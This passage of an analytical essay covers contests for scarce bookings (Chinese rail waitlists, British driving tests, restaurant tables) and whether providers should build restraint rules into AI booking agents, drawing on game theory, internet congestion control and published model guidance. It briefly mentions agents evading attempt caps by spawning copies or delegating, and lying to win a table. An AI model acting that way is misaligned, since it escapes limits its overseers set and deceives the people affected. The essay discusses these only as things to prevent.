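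Travellers can also compete by making more waitlist requests. Each buyer may have up to six orders, each with up to 60 combinations of train and date, or 360 in all. In Huanqiu's *怎么提高候补成功率?* (2026), railway staff advise people to add as many as they can. If everyone does, each train's list gets longer and the number of seats stays the same. But a traveller who accepts several trains can fill a seat that might otherwise stay empty.

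The railway also relies on blocking. By 19 September, during sales for the 2026 autumn holidays, it had moved 7.117 million transactions into a slow queue and refused to issue 1.331 million tickets, according to Xinhua's *铁路12306持续识别遏制恶意抢票行为 维护公平售票环境* (2026). Mass grabbing therefore continued seven years after the reform. We can't tell from these counts whether it had grown or shrunk, because they also depend on how well the railway detects it.

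It is just as hard to say how much the waiting list improved travellers' chances, because there is no figure to compare with the 70% success rate from before 2019, when there was no list. The railway also adds trains where the list shows heavy demand, and by 2024 it was checking buyers' identities against a national database, according to the State Council of China's *Authorities take steps to secure train ticket supply* (2024). That article describes a teacher who filed more than 20 waiting-list requests and still turned to unauthorised platforms before she got a ticket.

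A batch lottery could remove the remaining race to join the list early. The railway would treat everyone who joined in the first hour as having arrived together and draw their order at random. *Black market for appointments* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of research by Hakimov and colleagues, mentions overbooked trains as a suitable use, since the method depends on checking who turns up.

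### Driving tests in Britain

Britain kept first come, first served for driving tests and changed who may book instead. A test costs £62 on weekdays and £75 at other times, but bots and resellers had been taking slots and selling them to learners for more. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, brought in new rules in three steps in 2026:

- From 31 March, learners could change a booking only twice. The previous limit was six, according to About Manchester's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026).
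- From 12 May, only learners could book and manage their own tests. The ban covers driving instructors as well as businesses that look for cancellations.
- From 9 June, learners could move a test only to a nearby centre.

The limit on changes should reduce escalation even among honest learners. When six changes were allowed, a learner with an October test could let software exchange it for one in September, then one in August, and each exchange freed a slot that other people's software would try to book. With only two changes, a learner has reason to wait for a clearly better date. The restriction on moving tests makes it harder to book a slot at a quiet centre and transfer it to a crowded one.

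Instructors can no longer arrange tests for pupils around their own timetable. DVSA acknowledges in *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* that opinions were split, with some instructors arguing that they needed this flexibility.

Enforcement may be difficult. Learners have to confirm that they are the person who will take the test, but DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) states that the agency is not adding identity checks for now. A business that advertises cancellations is easy to find, but a personal agent that logs in with its owner's details looks much like the owner, and it isn't clear whether the law would treat it as a different person. The rules could therefore drive out commercial services while learners' own agents keep competing for slots.

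Even if waiting times fall, the new rules may not be the reason. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) also reports more than 158,000 additional tests between June 2025 and March 2026, the highest number of examiners since 2018 and help from military examiners. Additional tests shorten the wait regardless of who books them. Better evidence of the rules' effect would be a change in how quickly cancelled slots are booked, or in what resellers charge, at centres where the number of tests stayed the same.

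### Why a platform may keep the old rule

A restaurant may not care much which diners get its tables, as long as they show up. Hakimov and colleagues add that it may even like a system that brings in the customers willing to pay the most. Most of the waste falls on diners and the booking platform, so the restaurant has little reason to accept inconvenience to prevent it.

A lottery causes some inconvenience. Diners who have to wait an hour for an answer may book elsewhere, and some winners will have made other plans. On a quiet Tuesday, a restaurant would lose customers this way for no benefit. Checking names at the door also takes time, and organisers of large events often avoid it. Hakimov and colleagues suspect this is partly because organisers want a full stadium. FIFA used a lottery for tickets to the 2018 World Cup, but resale continued.

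Many people also think it is fair to serve whoever asks first, and China's railway staff describe their own system as fair for this reason. Someone who got up early to book may feel it is unjust to lose to a person who applied 50 minutes later, even if a program would have taken the slot under the old rule.

People who run an institution may have an interest in keeping it as it is. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, therefore advises reformers to change only the part that fails. A restaurant could keep instant booking on ordinary nights and use a lottery only for the first hour after it releases its most popular tables.

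Cancellations need a similarly small change. Resy already has a waiting list called Notify, which alerts people when a table becomes available. If it alerts everyone, the fastest agent gets the table. Resy could instead pick one person at random and hold the table for ten minutes, then try another if the first doesn't reply. Ten minutes is long enough for a person to answer without an agent, and a table that comes free at six could still be filled by seven.

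## Should providers make their agents hold back?

Agents will keep racing each other as long as booking platforms serve whoever asks first, but the companies that provide the agents could slow them down with restraint rules. A restraint rule is a limit that a provider builds into its agents, such as a cap on attempts or a ban on duplicate bookings. Meta's limit of 20 Muse phone calls a day is one example, though the restaurant staff who answer the calls may think it is too high.

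### Customers who compete with each other

Suppose 100 people want one table worth $50, and their agents compete in a raffle where each attempt costs a cent. If each person chooses independently how many attempts to make, each agent makes about 50 and the group spends $49.50 in total. If all 100 people use the same provider and it decides for them, only one of its customers can get the table, and it gains nothing from having them compete. It can therefore pick one customer at random and send a single request.

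If there are three providers of equal size, each wants the table for one of its own customers, so they compete like three people in the raffle. By the formula V(n − 1)/n, they spend a total of $33.33.

| Who decides how hard to try | Total spending | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| **100 separate users** | $49.50 | half a cent |
| **Three equal providers** | $33.33 | 17 cents |
| **Two equal providers** | $25.00 | 25 cents |
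| **One provider** | one cent | 50 cents |

Having fewer providers reduces the waste, but even two use up half the table's value. The figures also depend on every provider acting as a single player. Suppose one provider has 50 customers and makes only the attempts worthwhile for them as a group, while the other 50 people decide for themselves. The provider is now one player among 51. Its customers' total spending falls from $24.75 to 96 cents, but the chance that one of them gets the table falls from 50% to about 2%, so their combined gain falls from 25 cents to 2 cents.

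A provider makes its agents hold back because an extra attempt for one customer comes partly at the expense of its other customers, but competitors it doesn't serve then try harder and take the chances it gives up. Holding back therefore makes commercial sense for a provider with one or two large rivals, but very little for one with many rivals.

Customers may also undo the concentration. If three providers have 60, 30 and 10 customers, each provider still wants one table, so each spends the same and wins a third of the time. A customer of the largest provider then has a 0.6% chance of getting the table, and a customer of the smallest has a 3.3% chance. People who noticed would move to small providers, and new providers would have a reason to start up. With ten equal providers, spending would return to $45.

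### When only one provider slows down

A provider with half of the 100 users might choose a simpler rule and halve each customer's attempts, from about 50 to 25. If nobody else changes anything, each of its customers' chances of getting the table would fall from 1% to 0.67%, while everyone else's would rise to 1.33%. Anyone comparing the two services would see that the other provider's customers get the table twice as often.

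The customers who hold back still come out ahead financially. Each one's chance at a table is now worth 33 cents and costs 25 cents, which leaves 8 or 9 cents instead of half a cent. But the other 50 people gain about 17 cents each without changing anything, and a customer on a flat subscription who loses a table saves no money, because the provider keeps the savings on computing.

Even these gains depend on the other agents not changing their number of attempts. If their owners adjust, the best response is to raise their attempts from about 50 to 74. The total number of attempts then falls by only 0.5%, from 4,950 to 4,925, so the load on the booking platform barely changes. The restrained customers' chance drops to 0.5%, and they again gain less than half a cent. More of the saving would last if the other agents failed to adjust, as some small language models did in the repeated games described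 earlier, but a provider can't count on that.

### Whom the agent works for

Someone who sends an agent to book a table for a wedding anniversary expects it to try hard. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for "agent advocates", which act only in their users' interests, over platform agents, which serve the company that controls them. They expect that people will eventually use agents for most of what they now do online, so whoever sets an agent's limits will largely decide what its user can do. They warn that a company can use the techniques that make AI models behave well to enforce its own rules, whether or not those rules are legitimate.

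A provider could easily abuse a cap on attempts to favor its business partners. Meta, which has retail partners, could in principle let Muse search their shops freely, cap it everywhere else and present the cap as courtesy to other sites. A provider can partly address this concern by publishing its caps, applying them equally to all sites and telling owners when a cap has ended a search. Owners who dislike the cap could then switch providers, although Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to be hard once an agent has spent years learning about its owner.

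Agent advocates might run on their owners' computers, beyond any provider's control. A hundred such agents would compete as separate players, so together they would spend $49.50 on the $50 table. Kapoor and colleagues also call for open safety standards, which could limit repeated requests.

Such a limit is compatible with loyalty to the owner. Each owner would like their own agent to try harder and everybody else's to stop. If all 100 agents had to stop after one attempt, each owner would gain 49 cents on average instead of half a cent. A loyal adviser would therefore tell any owner to accept a limit on all agents, but to be wary of one on their agent alone.

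In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and a large group of co-authors, many of them at Google DeepMind, describe alignment (getting AI to do what it should) as a relation between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They argue that an assistant is misaligned if it favours its user too much at society's expense, or its developer over its user. They also discuss collective action problems, in which each assistant serves its user well but everybody ends up worse off. Tests of one assistant with one user will miss these problems. Their argument supports restraint in principle, but a provider can't use it to decide whether 20 checks a day is too many.

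### Selling persistence

Providers can also make money from escalation. Suppose 100 customers of one provider each make five attempts at the $50 table, and the provider offers a premium plan that makes ten attempts for an extra 20 cents. The first buyer's chance rises from 1% to almost 2%, which is worth 49 cents. If the other 99 already have the plan, the last buyer's chance rises from 0.5% to 1%, which is worth 25 cents. Each customer gains by buying whatever the others do, so all 100 pay. Each ends up with a 1% chance, as before. The provider collects $20, spends $5 on the 500 extra attempts and keeps $15.

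A provider whose customers compete with each other gains from escalation among their agents unless it charges them all the same. If its expensive plan offers a more persistent agent, it may be reluctant to cap attempts to get a slot.

A provider could instead charge for services that take nothing from other customers, such as comparing menus or rearranging a calendar. It could also sell priority in its own draw and still send the restaurant only one request. That would move money from customers to the provider without wasting much of it, but richer customers would get more of the tables.

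OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses a related conflict of interest. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. A model that follows this won't push the premium plan on people who don't need it. But a diner who wants a table at 4 Charles may need the premium plan once other diners have it, so honest advice would not stop the escalation.

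### How the internet learned to slow down

Software companies have built restraint into their products before. Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and the receiving computer confirms each one. If no confirmation arrives in time, the sender sends the packet again. In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Packets spent so long in queues that senders treated them as lost and sent copies, which made the queues longer.

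Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, published a remedy in 1988 that he had developed partly with Michael Karels. Each sender limits the number of packets it has in transit without confirmation. This limit, the window, changes as follows:

1. The sender starts with a window of one packet and adds one for every confirmation, so the window doubles with each round trip, to two, four, eight and so on.
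2. If a packet goes missing, the sender assumes that the network is full. It records half of its current window and goes back to one packet.
3. It doubles the window again until it reaches the recorded half, and from there adds only one packet per round trip until the next loss.
4. If a packet it has already sent again also goes missing, it doubles the time it waits before each further try.

Later versions usually skip the return to one packet and just halve the window. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed in 1989 that halving after a loss and growing by equal steps also makes shares more equal. Suppose a line can carry 100 packets, and one sender has 80 in transit while another has 20. When the line overflows, they cut back to 40 and 10. Both then grow by 25, to 65 and 35, and the line is full again. After another round of halving and growth, they have 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves each round,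 from 60 to 30 to 15.

When two senders share a crowded line, one that refuses to slow down can take most of the capacity because the other keeps slowing down. Nobody enforced the rule to slow down at first, yet most software complied. Jacobson's code went into the 1988 release of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, which other companies could copy, and a 1989 internet standard required the method. Users would have had to alter their operating system to cheat, and most didn't know the rule existed. Manufacturers probably had little reason to cheat for them, since hardly anyone chose a computer for how much of a crowded line it could take.

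Web browsers compete on speed, and they got around the rule by opening several connections at once. Each connection slows down as it should, but a browser with six connections gets roughly six shares of the line. If the only other browser on the line has two connections, the first gets about three-quarters of the capacity, which falls to half once the other also opens six. A 1999 standard advised browsers to open no more than two connections to a server. By about 2008 several major browsers had moved to around six, and a 2014 revision of the standard removed the numerical limit.

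In 2002, Aditya Akella and colleagues used mathematics and simulation to find the Nash equilibria that result when every sender on a network chooses its own settings selfishly. With the software of the early 1990s, losing several packets often forced a sender into a long pause, so aggressive senders hurt themselves and the network still worked reasonably well. Newer software recovered from losses more easily, so aggressive sending did less harm to the sender, and the equilibria became very inefficient. A simple change to the network's equipment, which made it discard more packets from the heaviest senders, restored most of the efficiency.

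A booking platform could copy this by ignoring a larger share of requests from the accounts that send the most. It would also have to tell agents when to slow down, because an agent that finds no table can't tell whether the site is overloaded. Websites have a standard "too many requests" reply for this, which can include the number of seconds to wait.

Without such a signal, a rule borrowed directly from Jacobson could work badly. An agent that starts by waiting 18 seconds and doubles the wait after every failed check would check 13 times in the first day instead of 4,800. By then its checks would be about ten hours apart or more, and it would almost certainly miss a seven o'clock table that somebody cancelled at six. Retry limits make more sense for errors and overload than for pages that load properly and show no tables.

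A few companies set the defaults for personal agents, as they do for operating systems. But the providers' incentives are closer to those of browser makers, because customers notice which agent gets the table. Restraint also brings smaller gains here than it did on networks. Jacobson's congestion control method let far more data through a crowded network once senders adopted it, whereas restraint among agents doesn't increase the number of tables in a restaurant.

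### Letting somebody else set the limit

If restraint is worthwhile only when it binds everyone, an outside party may have to impose it. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) call such a party a mediator. They treat agent design as a game that people play before any agent acts. Each person chooses a model, instructions and tools, and the best choice depends on what the others choose.

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but also gives its owner a larger share. The table shows the payoffs they chose for illustration.

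| Situation | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free choice: cheap models, with the tool** | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| **Tool banned: cheap models** | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| **Strong models, without the tool** | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Both parties would prefer strong models without the tool to the result of free choice, but each does better by switching to the cheap model. Banning the tool leaves the parties better off overall, though the one that loses it ends up slightly worse off. A cap on attempts could similarly save money overall but disadvantage owners whose agents try hardest, giving them a reason to oppose it.

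A mediator can also change the payoffs of different choices, sometimes just by promising a payment. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two parties whose agents must use the same format to communicate. Each party prefers a different format, and both lose 2 if the formats don't match. If the mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 for sticking to its preferred format when the second doesn't use that format, the first will always stick to it. The second then does better by using it too, so the mediator never has to pay.

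Private recommendations are even gentler. A mediator draws a plan at random and tells each agent only its own part. The plan works if no agent gains by departing from its part. This could keep ten agents that all want eight o'clock from colliding. If the mediator assigns each agent a different half-hour, the one assigned half past eight is sure of a table. If it asked for eight o'clock instead, it would have to compete with the agent assigned that time and might get no table.

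Recommendations alone can't end a contest for a single table. If the mediator tells one agent to try and the other 99 to stay away, any of the 99 can make one attempt for a cent and have a 50% chance of a table worth $50. To end the contest, the mediator needs a fee or an enforceable limit.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans and charges both have drawbacks. Banning a legitimate tool can discourage innovation or push people to get around the ban, and it works only where the mediator controls what agents can use. Charging requires a system that already meters and prices resources. Open-source projects often have nobody with the authority to do either.

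Providers could instead agree on a limit among themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can work together, sorts the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A shared limit reduces wasteful conflict between agents, but the meetings to set it could also help rival companies collude, and competition authorities might object. If a booking platform publishes one limit for every agent, the providers don't need to agree on one.

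### What providers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance that covers people other than the user, mostly in general terms. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value, minimising harm, includes taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences. Another, care, includes considering the people affected and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent that loads a small restaurant's page 4,800 times a day arguably falls short on both.

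But the owner may be able to change that. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can override. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to prefer actions that are "minimally disruptive" to both users and non-users. This was one of the rules on side effects, which nobody outside the company could override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a note in the new version that moves control of side effects to the user level. An owner who says "check every second, I don't care about the site" might therefore be obeyed. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

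A rule about side effects may also fail to cover the harm from escalation. One check costs a platform perhaps a tenth of a cent, so a model that evaluates each action separately will treat the next check as acceptable. The larger losses come from thousands of agents making the same checks, and no single agent can prevent them.

OpenAI's 2025 rules on autonomy are closer to an attempt cap. A model given a long task had to agree on limits with the user, such as a maximum cost and a deadline, and stop when a timer ran out. In one example, a model confirms a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking a trip to London. For a restaurant reservation, an owner might agree to let the agent try until Friday and spend no more than $2. These limits protect the owner from surprises, but they would also end searches that have gone on too long. Any helper agents had to work within the same limits,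 so an agent couldn't escape a cap by starting copies of itself. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has now added a note against getting around restrictions by delegating.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for, whom it calls principals, from everybody else. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. On a natural reading, an agent built on Claude may press a restaurant for a table and has no duty to leave it for a stranger, but it may not lie to get the table, for example by claiming that the user's father is dying.

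Anthropic's guidance for Claude also covers other people's agents, including other copies of Claude. Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. This guidance matters little on a booking page, where rival agents don't communicate with each other.

Anthropic says that when a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows safety codes. The comparison fits bookings well, except that no equivalent code limits how often an agent may check for a table. Anthropic generally ranks ethics above helpfulness, but that ranking gives little guidance when the harm to each rival diner is a slightly lower chance of getting a table.

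Businesses that build products on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, which makes them responsible for appropriate use. A startup that sells a Claude-based booking agent would therefore normally decide how often the agent checks for open slots. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as the guidance describes. Ordinary software can enforce a numerical limit more reliably than a model's judgment can, by refusing to send any request that exceeds it.

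### Four rules and who could check them

A provider that wanted to go beyond general principles could choose among several specific rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | How people could get around it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on attempts** | Endless checking | Using agents from several providers | The provider, or a platform for its own site |
| **One live booking per need** | Holding spare tables | Booking the second table by hand | The provider, across all platforms |
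| **Honest self-identification** | Agents posing as people | Using an agent that doesn't identify itself | A platform, if agents sign their requests |
| **Respect for site limits** | Overloaded sites | Spreading requests over several accounts | The platform |

A cap saves the most money when it applies to everyone. In the contest for ten tables, 100 agents make about 470 one-cent attempts each and spend $472 in total. If every provider capped its agents at 50 attempts each, the total would fall to $50 and each owner would still have a 10% chance of getting a table. The cap would do little at a noon release, where a single fast request can win. Providers would also have to make their agents wait a random time before asking, and the agents of any provider that didn't would get the tables.

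Caps also ignore differences in need. Someone who needs a visa interview to start a job has a better claim to 500 checks than someone who wants a restaurant table. A provider could set higher caps for appointments like visa interviews, which is safer than raising the cap for anyone who claims to be desperate.

The ban on duplicate bookings is the easiest rule for a provider to defend on its own. It costs an owner little, about $10 in the earlier example of diners who held two tables, and it frees a table for someone else. A provider is also better placed than a platform to apply it, because the agent can see both bookings it made, while Resy can't see a table booked through OpenTable. The agent can also tell a family that wants lunch and dinner on Saturday from a diner who can't choose between Italian and Thai.

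Requiring agents to identify themselves is riskier for a provider, because sites can then block them. The rule is simpler on the telephone, where an agent like the one that called Bouchon Racine could say in its first sentence that it is an AI.

A provider that wants its agents to respect sites' limits has to decide which limits to follow. A limit of 20 checks an hour protects a restaurant's website from overload, while a shop that bans all agents may be trying to prevent price comparison. The provider could commit to following any limit that also applies to people, and leave the rest to courts and negotiation. It would then still be in dispute with Amazon but not with most restaurants.

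Owners can't easily verify whether their agents hold back, because they see the booking but not the attempts behind it. An outside tester could set up a website for an imaginary restaurant with one free table, send each provider's agent to book it, and count the requests. Repeating the test with several agents at once would show whether they try harder when they have rivals. The test is less reliable for agents that run on their owners' computers, because an owner can change the software afterwards. The only dependable limit on those agents is one that the booking platform enforces.
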